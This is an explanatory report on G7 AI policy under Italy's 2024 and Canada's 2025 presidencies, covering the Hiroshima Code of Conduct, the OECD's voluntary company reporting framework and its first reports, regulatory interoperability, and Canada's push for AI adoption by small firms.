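# AI at the G7 under Italy in 2024 and Canada in 2025: interoperability, company reporting and adoption

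## How the G7 works on AI and what it had agreed by 2023

The Group of Seven (G7) is an informal forum in which the leaders of seven wealthy democracies meet each year to coordinate policy. The members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union (EU) also takes part. *What Does the G7 Do?*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, calls the EU a "nonenumerated" member, which in practice means it attends summits but never chairs them. CFR puts the seven countries' combined output in 2025 at about 45% of the world economy.

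In 2023, under Japan's chairmanship, the G7 agreed a set of principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. These were aimed mainly at generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) and the large foundation models underneath it. Italy, which took over the chair in 2024, looked for a way to show how companies apply the code. Canada, which followed in 2025, gave priority to adoption, meaning the use of AI by firms and public bodies. Both had to work through a group with very little administrative structure of its own.

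### A group without a secretariat

The G7 has no legal existence and no permanent secretariat, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2025), so the country that holds the presidency runs its work. That country hosts the leaders' summit, organises the meetings of ministers and technical experts, provides the resources and decides which outside countries to invite. France, which holds the presidency in 2026, set up seven ministerial tracks and almost 60 working groups. The leaders' personal representatives, called sherpas, negotiate the texts before the summit. Each presidency lasts from January to December and rotates among the seven countries in a fixed order, according to the Japanese Foreign Ministry's *The G7*.

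The presidency also sets the priorities, which is its main power. That power is limited because members usually decide by consensus, as G7G20 Documents' *About G7* notes. A host can propose a subject and write the first draft, but it can't make the other six members agree. Because a new chair can change what the group discusses each January, differences between one year's texts and the next don't necessarily mean that any member has changed its mind.

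G7 texts come from both leaders and ministers. Leaders set a direction and instruct their ministers, who do most of the drafting and send the results back to them. A communiqué is a text that all the members have agreed. A chair's summary is the host's own account, issued in its own name. Members can also agree joint statements on single subjects, and have relied on these lately. CFR records that the 2025 and 2026 summits both ended without a joint communiqué.

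G7 texts are political commitments rather than treaties and are not legally binding. A government that wants to give one legal force at home has to legislate for it. According to the German Health Ministry's *The Group of Seven*, other countries and international organisations still follow G7 decisions because of the members' combined economic and political power.

For technical work, the G7 turns to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries that includes all seven members. The OECD works for the G7 at the invitation of each presidency, and its staff stay in place when the presidency changes. It had also started work on AI early. G7 ministers began discussing AI principles in 2016, two years before G7 leaders made commitments on AI at Charlevoix in Canada, and that discussion helped to produce the OECD AI Principles of 2019. Jerry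 Sheehan, the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, told Japan SPOTLIGHT in March 2024 that these were the first intergovernmental standards on AI. By then the OECD was tracking more than 1,000 AI strategies and initiatives in 70 countries and jurisdictions and had a network of more than 400 experts.

Sheehan also acknowledged that the OECD has no formal means of enforcing its recommendations. It relies on peer review and on openness about what countries are doing. So the G7 gives its technical work to a body that can compare and publish but, like the G7 itself, can't compel anyone.

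### The Hiroshima AI Process

On 30 April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the G7's digital and tech ministers (2023) declared that they needed to take stock of generative AI promptly and planned talks on it. Three weeks later, in the communiqué of the Hiroshima summit, the G7 leaders told ministers to set up a "Hiroshima AI process" through a working group, together with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI, a group of governments that the G7 had helped to launch in 2020), and to hold the discussions by the end of the year. Their suggested topics included copyright, transparency and disinformation.

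In July and August, OECD staff compiled a report on the risks and opportunities that members thought most important. On 7 September the G7 ministers (2023) endorsed the report for presentation to leaders, along with ten draft principles. On 30 October the leaders welcomed the finished Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct, each with 11 items, in their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023). The item added since the September draft covers training data, personal data and intellectual property, which the ministers had said then that they were still working on.

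In the last step, on 1 December, the G7 ministers (2023) endorsed a four-part package: the OECD report, the Guiding Principles, the Code and a set of joint projects, for example on countering disinformation. They also extended the Guiding Principles to everyone who builds, deploys or uses advanced AI, and added a twelfth principle on responsible use, which covers topics such as digital literacy. The Code applies only to developers and has no twelfth action. Under each of the 11 headings the two documents share, the Principles have a single sentence and the Code adds detailed guidance.

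In shortened form, the actions in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* are:

1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, including before release.
2. Find and deal with vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release.
3. Report publicly what each system can do, what it can't, and what it is suitable for.
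4. Share information and report incidents to other developers, governments and researchers.
5. Adopt and disclose policies for governance and risk management.
6. Invest in security, both physical and digital, including against insiders.
7. Give users ways to recognise AI-generated content, such as watermarks.
8. Prioritise research on safety, security and risks to society.
9. Prioritise AI that helps with the climate, health and education.
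10. Support international technical standards.
11. Manage data quality, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The actions vary a lot in detail, and the first takes up more than a page. Under it, developers should test systems in secure environments at several points before release, using both their own staff and outsiders, with methods that include red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). The risks to consider include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, models that copy themselves or train other models, and a chain of events that could harm an entire city. Under the third action, developers should publish a transparency report for every significant new release that includes the red-teaming results.

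The language is soft throughout. Organisations "should" do things, or the G7 "encourages" them to, often "as appropriate". Rapson (2024), in *The G7's Response to AI Governance*, a commentary for the University of Toronto's G7 Research Group, called the wording relatively weak. She objected that the G7 had committed no money to safety research and had suggested security controls without specifying them. The second objection is a little harsh, because action 6 of the Code gives examples, such as limiting access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and running a programme to detect insider threats. She is right, though, that the Code sets no security level that a company must reach.

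The larger gap was that nobody outside a company could see whether it followed the Code. In the Code itself, the G7 governments promised to develop proposals for "monitoring tools and mechanisms". In December the G7 ministers included this promise in their work plan for Italy's presidency, along with a website that would list the organisations committed to the Code. The US developer Inflection AI declared its support as soon as the Code came out, in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, and noted that the Code built on promises companies had made at the White House that July. But declaring support did not show whether a company then ran the tests. Transparency reports might have helped, but the Code gives only examples of what to put in them, with no common set of questions that would let a reader compare companies. Developers got such a questionnaire only in February 2025, when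 the OECD launched its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

### What interoperability means

The G7 wanted its members' AI rules to work together but never set out to write one law for all of them. In almost identical sentences, ministers in April 2023 and leaders in May stressed "interoperability between AI governance frameworks" and accepted that members' approaches and policy instruments might vary. In September, G7 ministers said members could use legislation, voluntary commitments or any mixture of the two.

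Interoperability here means that different national AI rules can work together, so that one set of practices or documents can serve in several countries. A common test, described by the Partnership on AI (2024), a non-profit coalition, is whether complying with one framework makes it easier to comply with others. Harmonisation goes further and means having the same rules everywhere. Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's certificate or licence even if the rules behind it differ from its own. United Nations University's *AI Governance Arbitrage* proposes that countries recognise one another's safety certification in this way.

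Writers on the subject often blur interoperability, harmonisation and mutual recognition. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026), from CEIMIA, a Montreal centre of expertise on AI, defines regulatory interoperability as the consistency and overlap of rules, which sounds close to harmonisation. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, distinguishes interoperability from identical rules but then explains it as "mutual recognition and harmonization". The distinction matters because the three require very different things of governments. Harmonisation requires a parliament to change its law, and mutual recognition requires a regulator to trust a foreign regulator's approval, while interoperability can begin with agreement on terms and questions.

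Suppose a company builds a system on a large language model to help control electricity grids, and sells it in the EU, Japan and the United States. Before release, it hires testers to try to trick the system into sending dangerous commands. They succeed a few times, so the company fixes the flaw, and the testers fail when they try again. The company now has to describe this one risk assessment to three audiences.

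The company ends up writing three documents about the same tests, one each for the EU, the US and Japan. For the EU, it first has to settle the system's category. The AI Act sorts systems by their purpose and by who uses them, and critical infrastructure falls under "high risk". An American customer may prefer the tests set out according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, under which the company estimates the likelihood and severity of each harm. In Japan the reference would be the AI Guidelines for Business, which several ministries published in April 2024.

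With harmonised rules, the company would write one document and file it with all three governments. With mutual recognition, it would get approval in, say, the EU, and the other two governments would accept that approval without reviewing the tests again. With interoperable rules, all three governments would keep their own requirements, such as the EU's categories, but use common terms for the test, the flaw and the fix. The company would write that core once and add a short local part for each market. Sheehan had something like this in mind when he told Japan SPOTLIGHT that a uniform approach would be hard to reach, and that the OECD was already considering how companies could demonstrate compliance with the Code consistently across countries.

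Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025) argue in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* that interoperable rules across the G7 would spare companies duplicate compliance costs, since most global companies that develop advanced AI are based in a G7 country. They compared the members' rules with the Code and found a high degree of interoperability already. They also argue that a voluntary code could gain force in two ways. Companies may follow it because they expect regulation or because contracts and courts begin to refer to it, and governments may write its contents into their own laws.

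That may be too hopeful. In an earlier commentary, *The Path to Trustworthy AI*, written in 2023 for the Washington think tank CSIS, Habuka himself warned that the members had all agreed on "risk-based" rules but meant different things by the phrase. The EU sorts systems into classes, whereas the US framework has each developer weigh the probability and size of each harm. The grid company runs into this difference. He also didn't think technical standards would be enough by themselves, although the G7 ministers' action plan of April 2023 promoted them as a route to interoperability. A company can meet an international standard and still face conflicting legal demands if governments don't tie their rules to it.

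### Where the members stood, and the question they left open

As 2024 began, the EU was completing a binding AI law that covers all industries and Canada had proposed one, while Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred guidance and rules for particular sectors. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI the same day the G7 released the Code, as VentureBeat noted in *To promote safe, secure, trustworthy AI, G7 introduces voluntary code of conduct*. Since then, the EU's act has entered into force, Canada's bill has lapsed, President Trump has revoked the Biden order, and Japan has passed a law that promotes AI and carries no penalties. The EU's approach therefore differs more from the others' than it did at the start of 2024.

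The G7's emphasis also seemed to shift. Most of the Code concerns risk, but action 9 promotes useful AI, and the leaders said from the start that they aimed to maximise the technology's benefits while mitigating its risks. In June 2024, as leaders met in Apulia under Italy's presidency, Rapson expected economic competition to dominate because the G7 began as an economic club. A year later, under Canada's presidency, the leaders issued a statement on "AI for Prosperity", which the French Foreign Ministry summarises as a set of ways to strengthen adoption, particularly among small and medium-sized firms. Observers disagree about whether the G7 moved from managing AI's risks to promoting its use over those two years. They disagree more sharply about whether such a shift would be a retreat from half-finished work on risk or the natural next step after ministers had passed that work to the OECD.

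## Italy's 2024 presidency and the case for shared company reporting

When Italy took over the presidency in January 2024, the G7 had finished its Code of Conduct but had no way to tell whether any company followed it. By the end of the year, Italy and the OECD had produced a common questionnaire that developers would answer publicly.

The case for shared reporting starts from the expectation that G7 members will keep regulating AI differently. Governments that can't agree on rules may still agree on what a company should disclose. A developer could then describe its risk management once, in terms that both a regulator in Brussels and a customer in Osaka understand. The OECD (2026) says it aligned the reporting form with several existing risk-management systems to promote interoperability. Japan has pressed the same argument since its own presidency. Speakers at a New Delhi event co-hosted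 by its communications ministry discussed how voluntary reporting could complement national policies and bring about "convergence where it matters most for safety and rights", according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026).

Supporters also expect reporting to make developers accountable. Once a company has publicly described its practices, customers, employees and journalists can hold it to that description.

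The best precedent is climate reporting. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) trace its history in *Unmitigated?*, a study of what 200 of the world's largest companies disclose about AI risks. Companies at first published emissions figures in whatever format they liked. An international task force recommended a common format in 2017, and some governments later made reporting compulsory. When the UK required listed companies to report their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to European peers. Saeri and colleagues place AI disclosure at the start of the same process. But the British cuts followed a legal requirement, so the precedent is better evidence for voluntary reporting as a step towards regulation than for voluntary reporting alone.

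### From Trento to the finished questionnaire

The G7's industry, technology and digital ministers met in Verona and Trento on 14 and 15 March 2024. In their declaration, the G7 (2024) ministers again accepted that policy instruments may vary, and encouraged members to "advance and reinforce interoperability between AI governance frameworks". They set no test for interoperability and no deadline for reaching it. They also commissioned a report on AI in small firms and a toolkit for public bodies.

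Annex 3 of the declaration had more practical effect. In it, the ministers planned to introduce tools for "monitoring the application" of the Code by organisations that commit to it voluntarily. They wanted to foster accountability and to understand the Code's "impact and effectiveness". The second aim was ambitious because it would require evidence that the Code had changed how companies behave.

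The G7 leaders met at Borgo Egnazia in Apulia in June. In their communiqué, they promised to "step up" their work on interoperability and gave more detail than their ministers had on how they would do it. They would share best practices, consult one another more, and work towards a shared understanding of risk management by deepening coordination between their AI institutes, such as Britain's AI Safety Institute, set up in 2023. The leaders looked forward to a pilot of the reporting framework before ministers met again in October. They also wanted a "brand" to identify organisations that report, which would give companies an incentive to take part, since reporting was voluntary. They asked their labour ministers for an action plan on AI at work.

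Pope Francis spoke to the leaders about AI on 14 June, the first pope to address the G7, according to the Associated Press' *Pope Francis becomes the first pontiff to address the Group of Seven* (2024). He read only part of his speech because of time limits, but the whole text entered the official record, according to the US Catholic bishops' conference's *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7*. The Vatican's *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024) contains the full text. Francis called AI "an exciting and fearsome tool" and distinguished a machine's choice, which rests on fixed criteria or statistics, from a human decision, which takes wisdom. His example was software that helps judges decide whether a prisoner may serve a sentence at home. He said it works from categories such as type of offence or ethnic origin and can't take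 into account that people change.

Pope Francis urged the leaders to ban lethal autonomous weapons. In their communiqué, they instead encouraged more states to endorse two existing declarations on the responsible military use of AI. On governance, his reasoning was close to Italy's. He argued that people who can't agree on a single set of values can still find shared principles, and cited the 2020 Rome Call for AI Ethics as an example. But he also said that it was up to politics to create the conditions for using AI well, which would require governments to do more than run a voluntary questionnaire.

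OECD staff tested a draft of the questionnaire that summer. Twenty organisations from ten countries took part, including developers, start-ups, research institutes and firms that audit AI systems, according to the Italian presidency's account in the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). None came from Italy or France. The presidency's account gives 9 July as the start of the pilot, but the G7 ministers' statement from Cernobbio, *Ministerial Meeting on Technology and Digital* (2024), gives 19 July. Both documents came out on 15 October and give 6 September as the end date, so one of the start dates is probably an error.

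At Cernobbio the ministers discussed the results, aimed to advance the framework by the end of the year and repeated the leaders' pledge on interoperability. The remaining work included comparing the draft with other AI reporting frameworks, to avoid asking companies for the same information twice. Italy announced that the questionnaire was complete on 23 December, eight days before its presidency ended. The Italian G7 Presidency's *G7 Digital & Tech Working Group Finalizes Reporting Framework* (2024) listed the aims as transparency, accountability, comparable information on risk mitigation and the spread of good practice, and no longer mentioned finding out whether the Code was effective.

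### How a company reports

The OECD opened the framework on 7 February 2025 and set 15 April as the first deadline. At least 13 companies had committed to take part, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025). All but Amazon had reported by the end of April, and Amazon reported in October.

The most thorough independent review is *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two Washington research and advocacy groups. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues explain that any organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI may report if it is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or GPAI or adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. This rule may exclude organisations from as many as 13 countries, including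 Indonesia and Nigeria, that belong to the HAIP Friends Group, a wider group of governments that support the process.

The first version had 39 questions in seven sections. Four covered identifying risks, managing them, publishing information about systems, and internal governance. The other three covered labelling AI-generated content, safety research, and work for the public good. The first question in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* is how the organisation defines or classifies AI risks, "such as unreasonable risks". In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), OpenAI answered that it tracks several categories of risk under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, and that a model with a "High" capability score needs safeguards. Anthropic answered the same question in its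 *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) by pointing to a section of its website.

Anthropic used such pointers for most of its report, including all eight answers on risk management and security. It replied directly to a question about staff training, saying that employees take security and privacy training when they join and every year afterwards, and learn about its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing risks from more capable models. Pointers save a company from writing the same thing twice, but they weaken the report as a record because the company can later change the linked page.

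The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires an organisation to answer every question, attest that its answers are accurate and report again at least every 12 months. OECD staff check that the organisation is eligible, no answer is missing and the links work, but they don't assess whether the answers are true. Organisations that finish appear under the HAIP Brand, which the OECD describes as neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the Code.

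The OECD may remove an organisation that gave false information or acted against its own report. Since its staff don't look for such cases, the evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as a former employee or a court case. This is weak accountability, but more than the Code had before.

### What the first reports showed

The OECD published the first 19 reports in April 2025. The list in the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* includes Google, Microsoft, most of Japan's large technology companies and a preparatory school in South Korea. Six more organisations had reported by the end of the year, bringing the first round to 25.

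In September 2025 the OECD published *How are AI developers managing risks?*, an analysis of the first 20 reports by Perset and Fialho Esposito. According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, which summarises the analysis, larger technology firms paid more attention to risks to society as a whole and had more advanced ways of evaluating them. Developers of highly capable models had set thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Companies that sell to consumers published documents about their models, while suppliers to other businesses disclosed information mainly in contracts. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but few used watermarks or similar technical markers.

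Several participants also said that writing the report had helped them internally, because technical, legal and executive staff had to work out who was responsible for what. This is probably the framework's best-supported benefit so far, and it doesn't depend on anyone outside the company reading the report.

Bogen and colleagues were more critical. They read 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those who had designed or used the framework. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, ten mixed that with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about its models. A reader comparing how two developers test for dangerous behaviour may therefore find a corporate policy in one report and an account of a specific model in the other. Companies rarely gave figures such as error rates, and many didn't make clear whether a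 practice was in place or only planned. The least detailed reports included some from developers that were under the closest public scrutiny and could have disclosed the most.

The reviewers blamed the questions as well as the companies. Many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", which invites a yes and a general statement. The reviewers partly defended the loose format because it let firms with fewer than ten employees take part alongside large cloud providers.

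The sharpest disagreement is about whether anyone should rank the reports. Participants told the OECD that they strongly objected because a ranking could penalise honesty and discourage companies from reporting. Their concern is reasonable, since a developer that admits to a failed test could score below one that never mentions testing. But comparison was one of the purposes Italy announced, and Bogen and colleagues note that companies may resist it because it would expose gaps in their practices. Without some comparison, a careful company gets little credit for its care and has less reason to report.

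### Version 2.0 and who has reported since

The OECD launched a revised reporting framework on 28 May 2026, alongside the G7 digital ministers' meeting in Paris. It had tested the framework with organisations from seven countries and wanted to make it easier to use for small firms, few of which had taken part (OECD, 2026). Of the 24 organisations in the Brookings review, 18 had at least 250 employees.

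The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* replaced many open questions with tick boxes. An organisation first identifies itself as a model developer, an application developer or a deployer (one that puts AI applications to use), and each question is marked with the roles it suits. New questions cover AI agents, which can plan and act with little supervision, and ask, for example, whether a person can interrupt them. Companies can also indicate whether a national AI safety institute took part in their testing, which connects the form to the cooperation between institutes that leaders promised in Apulia. Some questions still require written answers, such as who decides to release a system and what evidence that person needs.

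These changes address part of the criticism. An analyst can now count how many model developers use outside testers. But a company ticks the same box for "independent third-party red teaming" whether the testers had an afternoon or three months, and the form has space for the names of a company's metrics but not for the scores.

Saeri and colleagues identify a more basic gap. A company could complete version 2.0 without naming any of the risks it faces or saying which safeguard deals with which risk. Among the general-purpose AI developers in their sample, 85% publicly acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The sample covered only listed companies, so it didn't include OpenAI or Anthropic. Still, it seems that companies left to choose their own topics tend to avoid some of the most serious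 ones.

Participation has grown unevenly. The total was still 25 on 4 May 2026, according to *Hiroshima AI Process* (2026) by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group. By 30 November the OECD had published 35 more reports, all dated October or November.

| Where the organisation is based | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026, to 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
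| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| Italy | 0 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | 0 |
| Outside the G7 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

France accounts for all of the net increase, in the year it holds the presidency. Japan, which began the Hiroshima process, has the most reports over the two years. No organisation from Italy has reported, even though the Italian presidency commissioned the framework. This pattern suggests that companies report more because their own government asks them to than because customers or investors want to read the results.

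More than 50 organisations pledged in May to use the new version, but only about 20 of them had done so by the end of November. The French model developer Mistral AI was among those that had not. Amazon and SoftBank had not renewed their 2025 reports, although the rules require them to do so every year, and Meta has never reported. Many of the newcomers, such as the Paris transport operator RATP, use AI or build applications with it. Their reports may help their customers, but they add little to what the public knows about the developers of advanced AI for whom the G7 wrote the Code.

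### Whether a report can replace other paperwork

Interoperability would help the company from the previous section, which sells a system for controlling electricity grids, only if its HAIP report reduced its work in the EU, the United States or Japan.

So far there is no sign that it would. On its page of published reports, the OECD warns that taking part "does not constitute compliance with, or equivalence to, other frameworks". No G7 government committed in the Trento, Apulia or Cernobbio texts to accept a report in place of its own forms. Meanwhile, the EU and California have introduced separate legal duties, which Saeri and colleagues describe. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to a state agency, which keeps those reports from the public.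 A yearly public questionnaire can't replace confidential reports of particular incidents.

In addition, most HAIP reports describe how a whole organisation manages AI, whereas the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires covers a particular system. Even a sympathetic regulator couldn't approve the grid software based on a report about the company's ethics committee and security training.

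Supporters can reply that the common form helps at an earlier stage, by getting companies used to the same terms. Version 2.0 lists the US risk framework, the main international standards and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and companies tick the ones they use. The grid company could then reuse its description of how it tests systems and who signs off on them, and add the results for the product. This saving is plausible but unproven, and the first real evidence might come from an optional question the OECD has added about the staff time and money companies spend on compliance.

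Governments could also put the reports to use. Bogen and colleagues suggest that public buyers count a good report in a company's favour when they award contracts. Regulators could go further and accept parts of a report as the organisational section of the filings they require. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems until at least December 2027, which leaves some time to arrange this. Until a regulator agrees, the grid company that files a HAIP report must write four documents instead of three.

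## Canada's 2025 presidency and the case for adoption

The G7 wrote its Code and commissioned the reporting framework mainly for AI developers, but most firms only use AI that others have built. Italy's presidency had also done some work for those firms, public bodies and employees. When Canada took over in January 2025, it made the use of AI its priority.

### The groundwork under Italy

In Rome on 10 October 2024, the G7 industry and technology ministers welcomed a report on what helps and hinders AI adoption in small firms (G7, 2024). According to the OECD's *AI adoption by small and medium-sized enterprises* (2025), that report concentrated on manufacturing and covered factors including computing power, digital skills, money to invest and managerial skill. Canada commissioned the OECD paper to extend the work to every sector.

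Five days after the Rome meeting, Italy launched the *G7 Toolkit for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024) at Cernobbio. The toolkit, by the OECD and UNESCO (the UN agency for education, science and culture), is a guide for officials with examples from G7 governments. As PPC Land explained in *G7 launches toolkit to guide responsible AI use in government*, it guides officials from defining a problem through prototypes and pilots to full use. It also stresses data governance and monitoring.

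The labour ministers' action plan, which the leaders had requested in Apulia, deals with the "human-centered adoption" of AI at work. The closest assessment of it is a score for a related promise by the leaders, that AI would foster inclusiveness and equal opportunities at work. Rudolph and MacKellar (2025), in *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report*, scored each member +1, 0 or −1 on behalf of the G7 Research Group. France got 0, and the other six countries and the EU got +1. The average is 0.88, which is 94% of the way from −1 to +1.

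That score is high, but the standard was easy to meet. A member needed four "strong actions" in eleven months, at least one of which had to promote inclusion. Funding research on AI and jobs could count as a strong action. The analysts counted what governments did but didn't measure whether anyone got a better job or more training as a result.

### Why put adoption first?

*The SME AI adoption blueprint*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), explains the case for adoption by comparing AI with electricity and the steam engine, which made countries richer as ordinary businesses took them up. Most small businesses have yet to take up AI. Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) employ two out of three workers in OECD countries and produce 50% to 60% of value added, so an economy in which only large companies use AI would miss much of the gain.

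The OECD paper supports the claim that small firms lag in adopting AI. Across OECD countries, 14% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2024, up from 5.6% in 2020. The share was 40% among firms with 250 or more employees, 20.4% among medium-sized firms and 11.9% among those with 10 to 49 employees. Small firms were about half as likely as large ones to buy cloud computing but less than a third as likely to use AI. The gap in AI use remains between small and large firms of the same age in the same industry.

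ISED reproduces the OECD's figures for each G7 country:

| Country | Firms using AI, latest figure | Year | Larger firms' rate as a multiple of smaller firms' |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 20.5% | 2025 | 1.9 |
| Germany | 19.8% | 2024 | 2.9 |
| Japan | 18.4% | 2024 | 2.0 |
| Canada | 12.2% | 2025 | 1.9 |
| France | 9.9% | 2024 | 3.9 |
| United States | 9.3% | 2025 | 1.7 |
| Italy | 8.2% | 2024 | 4.7 |

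Larger firms are more likely to use AI in every country, but the table does not reliably show which country is ahead because each country runs its own survey. In the national figures for 2024, the rate was 18.4% in Japan and 6.2% in the United States. When OECD researchers used a common measure of AI in firms' core business for the same year, the United States had the highest rate in the G7, at 6.1%, and Japan had the lowest, at 1.9%.

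The OECD cites an estimate that AI could add between 0.2 and 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in G7 economies over the next decade, depending partly on how quickly firms adopt it. After ten years, productivity would be about 2% higher than otherwise at the low end and about 14% higher at the high end. By comparison, the American computing boom of the 1990s added between 0.5 and 1.5 points a year.

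In this argument, trust speeds adoption. A small firm without a lawyer may avoid AI because it can't tell what the law requires, or may use it carelessly and get into trouble. On this view, the Hiroshima work on risk helps adoption by giving customers and cautious managers some assurance. There is less evidence for this than for the lag in adoption. In the OECD's *Generative AI and the SME Workforce*, small firms reported concerns about copyright and regulation, but few had a negative attitude to the technology. Half of the SMEs in an OECD survey of four G7 countries said their employees lacked the skills to use generative AI, so training may help adoption more than reassurance would.

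It is also hard to show that adoption causes the gains. Firms that use AI are more productive than similar firms that don't, by over 4% in most estimates. But much of that advantage disappears once researchers account for cloud services and skilled staff, which suggests that firms that adopted AI were more likely to be well run already. Among SMEs that use generative AI, only 29% use it in their core activities. A government could therefore raise its adoption rate with little effect on output, for example by persuading thousands of firms to draft emails with a chatbot. The OECD says firms also need better connections, data and skills, and that the gains may take years to appear.

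Adoption was also rising quickly on its own. According to the OECD (2026), 20.2% of firms used AI in 2025, including 52.0% of large firms and 17.4% of small ones. Since the earlier figures, the gap between large and small firms had grown from 28 to almost 35 percentage points, but the adoption rate among large firms had fallen from 3.4 to 3.0 times the rate among small ones. Supporters of government help tend to cite the percentage-point gap, as the small-business association ICSB did in *SME AI adoption gap widens* (2026). A sceptic could cite the falling ratio to argue that small firms are catching up.

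### What business asked for

The B7, which represents the G7 members' main business federations, and the Tech7, which represents their technology industry associations, both urged the 2025 presidency to promote AI adoption. Marconi (2025), in *Taking Stock of Canada's 2025 G7 Presidency in the Digital Domain*, compares their requests with what the leaders agreed. The B7 wanted governments to lead and facilitate widespread adoption. The Tech7 was more specific and asked for incentives for SMEs and the public sector, responsible government purchasing of AI, and priority access to computing power for smaller firms. Both groups also wanted regulatory interoperability. The Tech7 said fragmented rules held back digital trade and cloud services, and the B7 said they complicated trade in ordinary goods and services, which now depend heavily on digital technology.

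Marconi concludes that these recommendations did a lot to shape the G7's discussions. The requests on SMEs and public services closely match the leaders' statement, but that doesn't prove the Tech7 influenced it. Italy had already put both subjects on the agenda, and the Tech7 issued its declaration in June, the month of the summit, by which time officials had probably drafted most of the leaders' statement.

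Business got less on interoperability. Marconi counts the leaders' promise to build on the Hiroshima process as a response, but in their AI statement the leaders endorsed cross-border data flows without repeating the Apulia pledge to make their AI rules work together. ISED returned to the idea in December, recommending in the Blueprint that members keep making their frameworks more compatible to reduce small firms' compliance costs.

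### The promises made at Kananaskis

The leaders met at Kananaskis, Alberta, from 15 to 17 June 2025. They issued six joint statements, according to the chair's summary from the Prime Minister of Canada. They couldn't agree on a text about Ukraine because the United States wanted weaker language on Russia, a Canadian official told reporters, according to Global News' *G7 leaders agree on AI adoption, critical minerals, but not Ukraine* (2025). They agreed more easily on AI, probably because the AI statement didn't require any member to change its laws.

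In that statement, "AI for Prosperity", the G7 (2025) leaders made four commitments:

| Commitment | Who was to act | What they were to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up adoption in the public sector | Canada | Launch the GovAI Grand Challenge and host "Rapid Solution Labs" to work on obstacles to adoption | None |
| | G7 AI Network (GAIN), a new group of members' government AI experts | Support the challenge, write a roadmap for scaling up successful projects, and build a catalogue of AI systems that governments can share | None |
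| | Ministers | Explore investments, including in large language models | None |
| Help SMEs adopt AI | All members, with the OECD and other partners | Carry out the AI Adoption Roadmap | None |
| Meet AI's energy needs and use AI in energy | Ministers | Deliver a work plan | End of 2025 |
| Widen access in developing countries | All members, through existing programmes | Share expertise and invest in local projects | None |

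The statement contains no sums of money, and only the energy plan has a date. The AI Adoption Roadmap, an annex to the statement, has four parts. Members would keep funding adoption programmes, including access to computing power; publish a "blueprint" of policies and case studies; expand exchanges of skilled people; and build trust by providing a toolkit for firms that deploy AI and publicising the OECD's reporting framework. The leaders "commit" to publishing the blueprint in the main statement, but only "intend to deliver" it in the annex.

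For workers, the leaders promised to carry out the 2024 labour action plan and compile a voluntary collection of good practices. Global News pointed out that they didn't explain how they would prevent the large job losses that some AI developers had warned about. That is a gap in the case for adoption, because a firm can become more productive by producing the same amount with fewer people.

### What the presidency published

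The energy plan came first and on time. G7 energy ministers agreed it in Toronto at the end of October, and Australia, South Korea and Ukraine endorsed it (G7, 2025). Its main purpose is to secure reliable and affordable power for data centres. Ministers also want to use AI to manage grids and to reduce the burden of regulatory reviews of energy projects, and they support voluntary ways of measuring how much energy AI models use. The plan lists subjects for cooperation but has no targets for power supply, no budget and no dates for individual actions, and members would apply it in line with "domestic priorities".

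In Montréal on 9 December, the G7 (2025) industry, digital and technology ministers presented the Blueprint and the toolkit for SMEs as finished, and said that work continued on the public-sector roadmap and catalogue. The leaders had promised a "common blueprint", but Canada launched the document, and the ministers jointly agreed only on the G7's *Statement on the SME AI Adoption Blueprint* (2025), which set out actions that governments and businesses could take.

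The Blueprint has recommendations on connectivity, computing and data, business strategy, skills, finance and regulation. Its most useful idea is that small firms need different kinds of help. ISED borrows an OECD scheme that sorts them by how advanced their AI tools are and how widely they use them:

- **Novices** use ready-made tools for isolated tasks. They need basic training and affordable internet and cloud services.
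- **Optimisers** use such tools across the firm. They need advice on coordination and safe use.
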